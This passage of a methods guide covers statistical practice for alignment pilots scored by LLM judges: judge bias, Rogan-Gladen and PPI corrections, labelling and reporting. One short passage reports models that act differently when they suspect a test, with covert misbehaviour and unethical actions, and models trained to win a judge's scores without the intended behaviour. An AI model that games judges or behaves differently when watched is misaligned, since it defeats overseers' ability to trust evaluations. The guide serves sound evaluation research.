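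The effect in DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other, and only very uneven judge errors could produce gaps that large. Qwen3-235B's gaps of 1.0 and 1.2 points could more easily come from such errors. A better check would be to have GPT-4.1-mini rescore all 1,440 answers from one pair of secure and insecure models, and to have people read a random sample of them.

In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) built a partial control for judge bias into their main measure. They used activation steering, which adds vectors to a model's internal activations while it writes, to try to make answers about climate policy emphasise one chosen value, such as social justice, without changing the emphasis on three others. They found that absolute scores were too coarse to pick up these shifts, so the judges compared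 each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that emphasised a named value more.

The main result is the steered answer's win rate on the chosen value minus its average win rate on the other three. If the judges favor steered answers in general, perhaps because they sound more opinionated, both win rates rise and the subtraction removes much of the bias. Few alignment papers include a control like this. A pilot could add one by also asking the judge about a property that the method shouldn't affect.

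A correction to the steering vectors raised the figure from 5.9% to 14.0%:

| | Win rate on the chosen value | Average win rate on the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the middle column. On average, the uncorrected answers already put no more emphasis on the other values than unsteered answers did. The corrected answers put less emphasis on them, and the measure counts this as success. Someone who wanted more about social justice might not have wanted less about accuracy. The judges may have made no mistakes, but the single figure makes their findings easy to misread.

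In *PolyAlign*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer as people would in each kind of conversation, in English and Chinese. Two LLM judges, from the Qwen and Llama families, scored every response on eight dimensions, including factual grounding, naturalness and safety. Human annotators also rated 100 outputs per method in each language, with four raters for each English output and two for each Chinese one. Comparing the judges' ratings can show whether a method's ranking depends on who is judging.

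A method's ranking can also depend on which property is measured. In automatic tests of one English model, a new preference-tuning method scored 0.541 for overlap with reference answers, against 0.308 for ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on similarity to the distribution of human responses, at 0.911 against 0.788. A single "alignment" score from a judge would hide this kind of trade-off.

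Gupta and colleagues checked Anthropic's Bloom tool more directly against people, comparing scores from 11 judge models with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for the 0.86 runs from about 0.75 to 0.92, and picking the best of 11 judges biases that estimate slightly upward. The transcripts covered several behaviours, so part of the correlation may come from differences between behaviours rather than differences between models on the same behaviour.

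Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Bloom could tell ordinary Claude models from versions instructed to show a particular quirk, and it succeeded for nine of ten quirks. This test is closer to a pilot because it compares two models on one behaviour. But a model explicitly instructed to misbehave is probably much easier to spot than one that a new training method has changed slightly.

Bloom's results may not apply to Petri, an earlier Anthropic tool in which one model probes another through simulated conversations and a judge scores the transcripts. Petri's judge scores many dimensions at once, and the results on long rule lists are a reason to check at least the most important dimensions separately. A team that uses either tool to evaluate a new behaviour needs labels for that behaviour.

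### Self-descriptions and the judge's character

Some alignment properties are traits, such as caution or deference, and a model's answers about itself may be a poor measure of them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves with ratings of their behaviour by 151 people and three LLM judges. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings averaged only 0.09 across five traits. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as much more guarded.

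On one trait, responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), models' self-descriptions correlated more strongly with the LLM judges' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). Differences in length and formatting didn't explain this. One possible explanation is that training gives many models a similar idea of a good assistant, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they grade others.

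The evidence for this is thin. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of 0.04, and such a difference could have appeared on any of five traits. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 23% even if no real difference exists. The paper calls the pattern suggestive. The pattern is still a good reason not to treat a model's self-description as confirmation of a judge's verdict, since the two can agree and both be wrong about what people see.

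The judge's own character can also shift its scores, as in Garg's story-rating experiment. In that experiment, being from the same model family as the story's author didn't help a judge recognise the author's character.

If a judge's character makes it stricter, so that it lowers every score by the same amount, the gap between A's and B's average scores won't change, but the gap in their pass rates can reverse. Suppose a score of 7 is a pass, all of A's answers score 8, and B's are split evenly between 6 and 10. All of A's answers pass and half of B's do. A judge that scores every answer two points lower would pass none of A's answers and still pass half of B's.

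*EigenBench* (2025) has models judge one another against a written constitution, and gives more weight to the verdicts of models that score well themselves. This assumes that a model whose behaviour fits the constitution better is also better at judging whether other models' behaviour fits. That may often be true, but a model can follow a rule and still fail to notice when another model breaks it. If most of the models misread the constitution in the same way, the weighting will favour judges that misread it that way.

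As with preference leakage, a method that trains a model to get high scores from a judge similar to the pilot's can raise the model's score in the pilot without producing the intended behaviour.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and we can't predict whether they will behave better or worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which reasoning about being evaluated reduced models' covert misbehaviour, and 2026 work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it read a scenario as a puzzle. If method B changes how often a model suspects a test, or what it thinks the test is for, B could come out ahead in the pilot but not in ordinary use, even if the judge graded every answer correctly.

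## Correcting judge scores with human labels

A calibration set is a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. It shows how the judge errs on the team's own material, and the team can use it to adjust the judge's scores. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the judge's error rates to estimate the true pass rate from the judged one. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's average error and subtracts it from the judge's average score.

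### Working backwards from the error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published their estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. It takes the formula for the judged pass rate, p, and solves it for the true pass rate, θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

The example judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. If these rates hold for both methods, the formula gives the true pass rates worked out earlier, 53.3% for A and 68.3% for B, which is a 15-point lead for B.

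Dividing by 0.6 raises the lead from 9 points to 15, but the larger lead is not stronger evidence, because the pilot has no more discordant prompts than before. The interval also widens, from [−1, +19] to [−2, +31]. The p-value is still 0.108 because the correction rescales the lead and its noise by the same factor.

That interval treats the error rates as known exactly. Lee and colleagues' formula also allows for having to estimate them:

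variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term.

Suppose people grade both methods' answers to 30 extra prompts, giving 60 labels, and the judge's measured error rates match the assumed rates exactly. If the team pools the labels and uses one J for both methods, the interval for B's lead is about −2 to +32, hardly wider than before. If the team estimates the error rates separately for each method, the interval is about −20 to +50. Pooling looks much more precise because it assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both methods, which a team would want to check.

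The correction removes bias when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates, 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. Intervals based on raw scores almost never contained the true pass rate, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time. On win rates from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals were reliable but 18 to 27 points wide.

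Lee and colleagues also compare the Rogan-Gladen estimate with a plain average of the human labels. For method A in the example, the plain average is better, because the Rogan-Gladen estimate has about 1.6 times its variance even with unlimited judge verdicts. When sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, the plain average has the lower variance at every pass rate. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat the plain average, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, so the better choice depends on the task as well as the judge.

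### Adding a measured correction

PPI doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled answers and adds the difference between the human and judge averages on the labelled ones:

PPI estimate = judge's average (unlabelled) + [human average (labelled) − judge's average (labelled)]

Suppose the team picks 30 of its 100 prompts at random, and people grade both methods' answers to them. B's lead might then look like this:

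| | B's lead according to the judge | B's lead according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 labelled prompts | 2 prompts (6.7 points) | 4 prompts (13.3 points) |
| 70 other prompts | 7 prompts (10.0 points) | unknown |

The judge understated B's lead by 6.7 points on the labelled prompts, so PPI estimates the lead at 10.0 + 6.7 = 16.7 points.

With few labels, that correction can be noisier than the human labels are on their own. A refinement called PPI++ therefore includes a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

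PPI++ estimate = human average (labelled) + λ × [judge's average (unlabelled) − judge's average (labelled)]

For B's lead, this is 13.3 + 3.3λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, setting it to 1 gives the plain PPI estimate, and setting it to 0.4 gives 14.7 points. Software computes the λ that minimises the variance, and this λ is close to zero for a poor judge.

The formula uses the judge scores only to adjust for differences between the labelled prompts and the rest. Here the judge scores gave B a smaller lead on the labelled prompts than on the rest, so the estimate is slightly higher than the one from human labels alone. If the judge overstates B's lead by the same amount on every prompt, the bias is in both judge averages and cancels. The correction works whatever the cause of the bias, as long as people have graded a random sample of both methods' answers.

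Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these estimators mathematically. They prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that for pass/fail grades PPI++ with the best λ makes the most efficient possible use of the data. Their formulas give these margins for A's pass rate in the example, with 30 labelled answers and 70 that only the judge has graded:

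| Estimator | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±30 points |
| Plain PPI | ±19 points |
| Average of the 30 human labels | ±18 points |
| PPI++ | ±15 points |

So two of the three corrections are less precise than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ improves on the human labels by only 3 points.

Rogan-Gladen's one real advantage is that it can reuse old labels. Suppose the calibration set comes from an earlier model with a true pass rate of 80%. The example judge would understate that model's pass rate by 2 points, so PPI would raise A's score from 62% to 64%, although the true figure is 53.3%. Rogan-Gladen would still get 53.3%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many of the answers are good. But they may well depend on which model wrote the answers, in which case the old labels would bias Rogan-Gladen's estimate too.

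In a simulated example from Arawjo, PPI recovers an effect that the judge's bias had hidden. A developer adds style rules that make an AI interview coach write more plainly, and the true improvement in its feedback is 1.5 points out of 25. The new feedback is shorter, however, and the judge favours longer feedback. On 60 practice sessions, the new version trails by 0.08 points in the raw scores (interval −1.15 to +0.98). After the developer grades 15 sessions under each version, the corrected estimate is a lead of 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). This is a favourable case for correction because Arawjo set the length bias to cancel the real gain almost exactly, but the correction still changed the verdict in only about 63% of repeated draws.

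### A case where correction made things worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the estimators on multiple-choice exam questions, with the answer key as ground truth. It compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

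In biology, which had 717 questions, Gemma 3 was truly ahead by 4.8 points on the test questions. The table shows its estimated lead in points, with 95% intervals:

| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
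| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as the shared set | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++, twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and both intervals exclude zero. The order is wrong because the judges' sensitivity differed between the two models. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, and Gemma 4 did almost the same, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3.

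The shared correction then magnified the error. Fiedler took the labels from Qwen's answers only, as a team might if it already had labels for its current model and wanted to test a challenger. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, so dividing by J turned a gap of −12.7 into one of about −33. Dividing by J is right when the judge has shrunk a real gap, but this gap came from the judge treating the models differently. Separate calibration avoided the confident wrong answer, but its interval was more than 100 points wide under one judge and nearly 100 under the other.

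Some of what counts as judge error here may be a difference in standards. The answer key covers only the final letter, while under Fiedler's prompt the judge assesses whether the reasoning is accurate and sufficient. If a model reaches the right letter through poor reasoning, its answer is correct under the key, but the judge can reasonably fail it. The same mismatch can arise in an alignment pilot if the human raters and the judge work from different instructions.

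PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true 4.8. Fiedler links this to the very low judge quality, but the published error rates suggest a simpler cause, an unlucky labelled sample. The widths of their intervals imply that Gemma 3 got roughly 81% of the labelled questions right and Qwen roughly 68%, a lead of about 13 points in the labelled third compared with 4.8 in the rest. With a poor judge, PPI++ relies mainly on the human labels, so it reproduced the inflated lead. The two judges shared that sample, so their similar results don't count as two separate failures. Such a large difference between the labelled questions and the rest is uncommon with 239 labelled questions, but it would be quite ordinary with 30 labelled prompts out of 100.

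Fiedler proposes checking two diagnostics before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is J for each model, since a low J makes any correction unstable. The second is ΔJ, the difference between the two models' J values, which should be near zero if the models are to share a calibration set. Both checks clearly failed in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, barely better than guessing, and ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13.

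A reassuring result on these checks is weaker evidence than a worrying one. In maths, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for ΔJ included zero under both judges. The true difference between the two models was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points under one judge and 5.7 under the other, with both intervals for the difference excluding zero. PPI++ estimated the difference at about 1 point or less. ΔJ can also be zero when a judge's sensitivity and specificity differ between the models in opposite directions, which is enough to create a false gap.

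On law questions, Mistral Large as judge put Gemma 3 ahead by 2.5 points, almost exactly the true gap of 2.6. But it scored both models at about 70%, when each got only about a third of the questions right. The two errors were nearly equal, so they cancelled in the difference, and a team that checked only the gap would have concluded that Mistral Large was an excellent judge.

These checks need far more labels than most pilots have. With 30 labelled answers per method, the 95% interval for ΔJ in the running example would extend about 0.43 on either side of the estimate. If B is no better than A and the judge passes more of B's bad answers, ΔJ is −0.19. That difference is too small to distinguish from zero with so few labels, so the team has no good grounds for using one calibration set for both methods and should use PPI++ with labels for each.

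### How many labels the judge is worth

The benefit of adding a judge can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of human-graded prompts that would give the same precision without the judge. Arawjo gives this formula for PPI++:

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab/N)]

N_lab is the number of prompts with human labels for each method, and N is the total number of prompts, labelled or not. The remaining symbol, ρ, is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, and the formula uses its square. For 30 labelled prompts, N_eff comes out as follows:

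| Total prompts | ρ² = 0.2 | ρ² = 0.4 | ρ² = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 42 | 52 |
| 300 | 37 | 47 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 49 | 72 |
| Unlimited | 38 | 50 | 75 |

The example judge has a ρ² of about 0.38 on single answers, so the middle column is roughly right for it. In a pilot of 100 prompts, adding its verdicts to 30 human labels per method is equivalent to having 42 labels per method. If B is truly 15 points ahead and people would give the two methods different verdicts on a quarter of the prompts, the margin of error is 17 points with the 30 labels alone, 14 with the judge added, and 9 if people grade all 100 prompts. Grading the other 70 prompts takes 140 more human verdicts, which is less than five hours at two minutes each. For many teams, grading every prompt is the better plan, and it removes any doubt about whether the correction worked.

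The gain may be even smaller in a paired comparison, where the relevant correlation is between the judge's and the raters' score differences on each prompt (+1, 0 or −1), because an error on either answer can change the difference. If this judge's errors on the two answers are independent and B's true lead is 9 points, ρ² for the differences is only about 0.25, and the 30 labels give about the same precision as 36 labels without the judge.

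Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 for pass/fail grades. Below 0.2, or a kappa of roughly 0.43, the judge isn't worth using. The 0.4 threshold assumes a large pool of judged answers. With 1,000 answers, a ρ² of 0.4 makes each human label as informative as about one and a half labels without the judge, but the gain is smaller in a pilot of 100. A team can plan its labelling with the R package that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

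*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human labels, however many judge verdicts it uses. The paper also shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, so such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

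The factor of two depends on several assumptions. Scores are pass/fail, and the estimator treats the judge as a black box, so it doesn't model which kinds of prompt the judge gets wrong. The judge must agree with the true labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model passes. Dorner and colleagues treat the upper limit as a sign that the judge is no more capable than the model, which makes sense only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

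That last assumption often fails in alignment work, because a model can find it easier to recognise a dangerous reply than to avoid writing one. The example doesn't meet the agreement condition either, because the judge agrees with people on about 81% of A's answers, well above A's true pass rate of 53%. The general limit still applies, and with a ρ² of 0.38 it allows a gain of at most 1.6 times. The factor-of-two limit becomes relevant for well-behaved models. If a model passes 95% of the time and the judge agrees with people on 90% of its answers, the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, larger savings appeared only when state-of-the-art models judged much weaker ones.

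Correction reduces statistical power especially when a team wants to show that failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test calculates how often the judge would flag answers if the model's failure rate were exactly at the limit, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty, including about the judge's error rates.

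Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 5%. The example judge flags 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, so it would flag 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 10% = 13% of the answers from a model at the limit. With 100 labelled answers, nearly all of them good, the allowance for uncertainty is about 5 points, so the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 8% of its answers. The judge would flag 10% of a perfect model's answers, so even a perfect model would usually fail the test. If people read the 100 answers and found no failures, that would rule out a failure rate much above 3%. Feng and colleagues call the power lost by estimating the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap", and they derive how good a judge must be before their test beats direct human grading.

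### Rules for collecting the labels

PPI's guarantees depend on how the team chooses which answers to label. Arawjo's main rule is to draw them at random from the answers in the study. If the team instead picks transcripts that look suspicious, or ones where two judges disagree, it will find more judge errors than a random sample contains, and the correction will be too large. Those labels are still useful for finding problems, but the team shouldn't treat them as a random sample in the estimate.

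For a paired comparison, people must grade both methods' answers to the same prompts. The correction needs the difference between the two answers' human scores on each prompt, which the team can't calculate if one rater grades method A's answers to prompts 1 to 30 and another grades method B's answers to prompts 31 to 60.

Raters shouldn't know which method wrote an answer. The worked examples in Arawjo's guidance use blinding, although it isn't one of the numbered steps. Blinding matters more here than in most studies because, if the raters favour B because they helped to develop it, PPI will move the judge's scores towards that bias. The raters shouldn't see the judge's verdicts either, since a person who has just read a confident explanation of why an answer fails may find it harder to pass it.

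The team also has to keep these labels out of the judge's development. If it reads the disagreements, rewrites the judge's prompt until they disappear and then corrects with the same labels, the judge will look more accurate on the labelled answers than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments like this as cheating. A pilot can set aside a separate batch for tuning, but with only 100 prompts this leaves few labels for the correction. If the judge is too poor to use, the team can analyse the human labels alone, or improve the judge and test it on new labels.

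Arawjo recommends a minimum of 15 human labels per method and a target of 30. Evalstats, the Python package that implements these recommendations, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15, and its main comparison function needs at least 50 judged items to apply the correction. These thresholds concern the reliability of the intervals and p-values, and meeting them doesn't guarantee enough power to detect a difference. If B's true lead is 9 points and a quarter of prompts are discordant, power is about 21% with 30 labels per method and a judge with a ρ² of 0.4, compared with 44% when all 100 prompts are graded by hand.

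A judge that disagrees with people on 9% of answers still has about a 6% chance of matching the raters on all 30, and PPI would then treat it as flawless. To account for this, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items per method, one where the judge is too lenient and one where it is too strict. This leaves the estimated bias at zero and widens the interval.

### When the human raters disagree

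The formulas treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Arawjo notes that PPI can work with imperfect raters but can't create a consensus among them.

The procedure for combining labels can decide which method wins. Suppose two people grade all 100 answers from each method:

| | Both pass | They disagree | Both fail |
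|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| B | 55 | 20 | 25 |

If an answer passes only when both raters pass it, A wins by 60% to 55%. If it fails only when both raters fail it, B wins by 75% to 65%. Averaging the two raters puts B ahead by 65% to 62.5%. *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses the second kind of rule, counting an error only when two annotators independently flag it.

Each rule defines a different estimand, and the correction will move the judge's scores towards the one the team chose. For a method meant to prevent dangerous advice, one rater's objection might be enough to fail an answer. For tone, averaging the raters' labels may be more sensible. The team should choose the rule before it sees the labels, because with results like these it could otherwise pick the winning method by picking the rule.

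Disagreement among human raters also makes it harder to choose a judge. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an ambiguous item may have no single correct label. The paper reports that choosing a judge by its agreement with combined labels can give a result up to 34% worse than using the alternatives the paper proposes.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, in which case the human labels contain errors too. If a rater mislabels 10% of good answers and 10% of bad answers at random, a true lead of 15 points shrinks to 12 in the labels. PPI then estimates the 12-point lead, because it treats the human labels as correct. Clearer instructions and a discussion of practice examples before labelling starts can reduce these errors.

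If the number of human verdicts is fixed and the goal is to estimate the average rater's verdict, splitting the prompts among raters usually gives a more precise estimate than having every rater grade the same few. The same person should still grade both answers to a prompt, so that a strict rater is strict with both methods. Having two people grade perhaps ten of the prompts would give the team at least a rough idea of how often its raters disagree.

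## Reporting a pilot result

Readers can check a pilot's conclusions only if the write-up includes the counts, the intervals and some account of the judge's errors. Many published comparisons leave out even the intervals. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 17% used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring.

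The 16% is approximate, because pairs of reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 across all questions). It also comes from benchmark papers, which may differ from alignment pilots. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that a difference reported without an interval isn't necessarily noise. A 20-point gap on 1,000 questions is convincing without one, but a 9-point gap on 100 prompts isn't.

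Evidence from 2026 on judge-based results is thinner. Rao and Callison-Burch's survey of 24 papers found that few explained how they counted ties. Arawjo cites 11 papers that ran significance tests directly on judge scores, and found only ten results for "prediction-powered inference" in a full-text search of the ACM's library of computing research. Neither figure is a rate, but correcting judge scores with human labels is evidently still unusual in that literature.

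### Published guidance

Official guidance consistently asks evaluators to report uncertainty. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft on automated benchmark tests, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and avoiding overgeneralised claims.

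The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives similar advice in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, using the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A second model's score of 87 may not show that it is better, because the two intervals overlap. That is correct for 83 against 87, but overlap is a poor test when both models answer the same questions. If the second model instead answers 90 correctly, including all 83 that the first got right, the intervals still overlap, but the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.016. A pilot should therefore report an interval for the difference, as Arawjo recommends, in addition to one for each score.

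There is also wide agreement that people should check the judge. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, recommends validating judges against human judgements on a representative sample. ISED wants evaluators to disclose the judge's prompt and version, and how far people audited its scores. Google's October 2026 advice, as summarised in Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), is to score the same output repeatedly, measure chance-corrected agreement with human experts, and use several judges. Google points out that if most test items are acceptable, a lenient judge can look accurate while missing the errors.

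A team could follow all of this advice and still report a false lead for B if the judge is more lenient towards B's answers. To address this, Fiedler asks for the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, all with intervals. The write-up should also name the sources of randomness that each interval covers. If the diagnostics look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking whichever estimator gives the most favourable result.

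Fiedler's checklist allows raw judge scores if the write-up labels them as uncorrected, while Arawjo tells researchers never to run statistical tests on raw scores. The right rule depends on the claim. A test on raw scores can show whether this judge would also favour B on other prompts, but it can't show whether B's answers are better. Arawjo's rule is sensible for claims about quality, and most readers will interpret a p-value in a results section as supporting such a claim.

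The official guidance fits alignment pilots imperfectly. NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which most alignment pilots measure. It suggests using 70–80% of the items to tune the evaluation and 20–30% for the final result, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. With 100 prompts, that split could leave 25 for the comparison, and power to detect a 9-point lead would fall to about 14%. It would be better to tune the judge on a small separate batch.

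These documents also mostly cover finished models, so a team comparing training methods has to decide for itself how to report its seeds, its training runs and the effort it spent tuning each method.

### What medicine expects from a pilot

Medical researchers have more experience with small first studies. Many medical journals ask authors to follow CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. In 2016, Sandra Eldridge and colleagues published an extension of it for pilot and feasibility trials. They treat a pilot as a test of whether the main trial is feasible, such as whether enough patients will enrol and stay until the end. Since a pilot is usually too small to test effectiveness, they advise reporting estimates of the treatment's effect with confidence intervals but without p-values. They also ask researchers to identify the study as a pilot in its title, justify its size, and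 report any criteria they had set for going ahead with the main trial.

An alignment pilot can have feasibility goals too. The team could measure the share of discordant prompts, how often the judge returns an unusable verdict, and how well human raters agree. It could decide in advance to go ahead with the full study if fewer than 5% of verdicts are unusable and the interval for B's lead extends to at least 5 points. The example pilot meets the second condition, because its interval extends to 19 points.

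Medical pilots are small because patients are hard to recruit and an untested treatment might harm them. An alignment team can often add several hundred prompts in an afternoon, so it has less excuse for running a study that can't test effectiveness. The medical approach fits better when human grading or repeated training makes a larger study expensive.

In 2006, Helena Kraemer and colleagues advised medical researchers against using a pilot's effect estimate to choose the size of the main study, and their advice applies unchanged here. The main study may be too small, or researchers may abandon a good treatment because the estimate happened to be low. In the example, the estimate gives little guidance on sample size. Detecting a true lead of 19 points, the top of the interval, with 80% power would take about 50 prompts, while detecting a lead of 1 point, which is also inside the interval,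 would take about 20,000.

### Four claims

A sentence such as "B did better than A" can mean at least four things, and they need increasingly strong evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The example pilot |
|---|---|---|
| This judge preferred B on these prompts | The recorded verdicts | Shown: 71 passes against 62 |
| This judge would prefer B on similar prompts | Enough unrelated prompts for the interval to exclude zero | Not shown: −1 to +19 points |
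| People would agree that B is better | Blind human grades for both methods' answers, with an interval that excludes zero | Not shown: −1 to +30 points |
| Method B is better than method A | Results by human standards from several runs per method, with equal tuning effort | Not tested: one run per method |

The claim about the pilot's prompts is a count of the recorded verdicts, so it needs no p-value. If the team wants to estimate the models' average performance on those prompts, it needs several answers to each one. Keller and colleagues note that the usual confidence interval is too wide for that estimate because it includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

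The interval of −1 to +30 in the table comes from the PPI++ correction, which uses the 30 prompts that people graded. Suppose they passed only B's answer on six of these prompts and only A's on two, and that 0.4 is the best weight for the judge's verdicts. B's corrected lead is then 14.7 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. The human grades put B ahead, as the judge's verdicts do, but there are too few of them to confirm that B is better.

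A study can support a claim lower in the table without supporting the ones above it. Enough human grades could show that B's answers are better even if the judge's scores did not differ. Conversely, ten training runs per method without any human grades could show that method B reliably produces models that this judge scores highly. That would be a result about the method, but it wouldn't show that people would rate those models highly too.

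A write-up should also name the base models and training settings in the same sentence as any claim about the methods.

### Two versions of a results paragraph

An overstated report of the example might read:

> Method B significantly improves alignment, raising the pass rate from 62% to 71%, a 15% gain over method A (p = 0.08). The judge shows substantial agreement with human raters (κ = 0.62), confirming that B produces safer models.

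Every number in it could be correct. A better version would be:

> We trained one model with each method from the same checkpoint, and each model answered the same 100 prompts once. The judge (version and full prompt in the appendix) passed 71 of B's answers and 62 of A's. It passed only B's answer on 17 prompts and only A's on 8, so B led by 9 percentage points (95% interval −1 to +19; mid-p McNemar test, p = 0.08). This doesn't establish that the judge would favour B on similar prompts. A rater who didn't know which method produced each answer graded both answers to 30 randomly chosen prompts. The rater passed only B's answer on six prompts and only A's on two. When we combined these grades with the judge's verdicts using PPI++, B's estimated lead was 15 points (interval −1 to +30). With only one training run per method, we can't separate the effect of the method from chance differences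 between runs. We think B is promising enough to test on new prompts with several runs per method.

The word "significantly" had to be removed because the p-value of 0.08 is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. It would also have suggested to many readers that the improvement was large.

The "15% gain" comes from dividing the 9-point difference by A's 62% success rate. Dividing it by A's 38% failure rate would instead give 24% fewer failures. Reporting the difference in percentage points avoids this choice, and readers can calculate either figure from the raw counts. They can also repeat the test using the split of 17 to 8.

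A pooled kappa can't rule out that the judge is lenient towards B, so the better version reports the human verdicts on the comparison instead. The write-up should still give the judge's error rates for each method, in a table or an appendix.

Claims such as "improves alignment" and "safer models" are broader than what the judge measured. The judge applied one set of instructions to one kind of prompt, and the write-up should describe what counted as a pass under those instructions. Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks often measure things with disputed definitions, such as harmlessness, so readers may not share the team's definition.

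"Produces" is a claim about the method in general, although the team trained only one model with it. The better version ends with a decision about what to do next, which the team can justify without a significant result. The interval and the fact that each method was run only once also belong in any abstract, because many people will read nothing else.

### When there is no clear difference

Suppose the 25 discordant prompts had split 13 to 12. An accurate report would be "the pilot found no clear difference (+1 point, 95% interval −9 to +11)". This result would not show that A and B perform equally well, because the interval includes differences as large as 9 points in A's favour and 11 in B's.

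To claim that two methods are about equal, a team needs to choose an equivalence margin before seeing the results. The margin is the largest difference the team would consider unimportant. The team claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin in both directions. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. Drug regulators use this rule for generic medicines. The 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's blood levels to the original's must usually lie between 80% and 125%.

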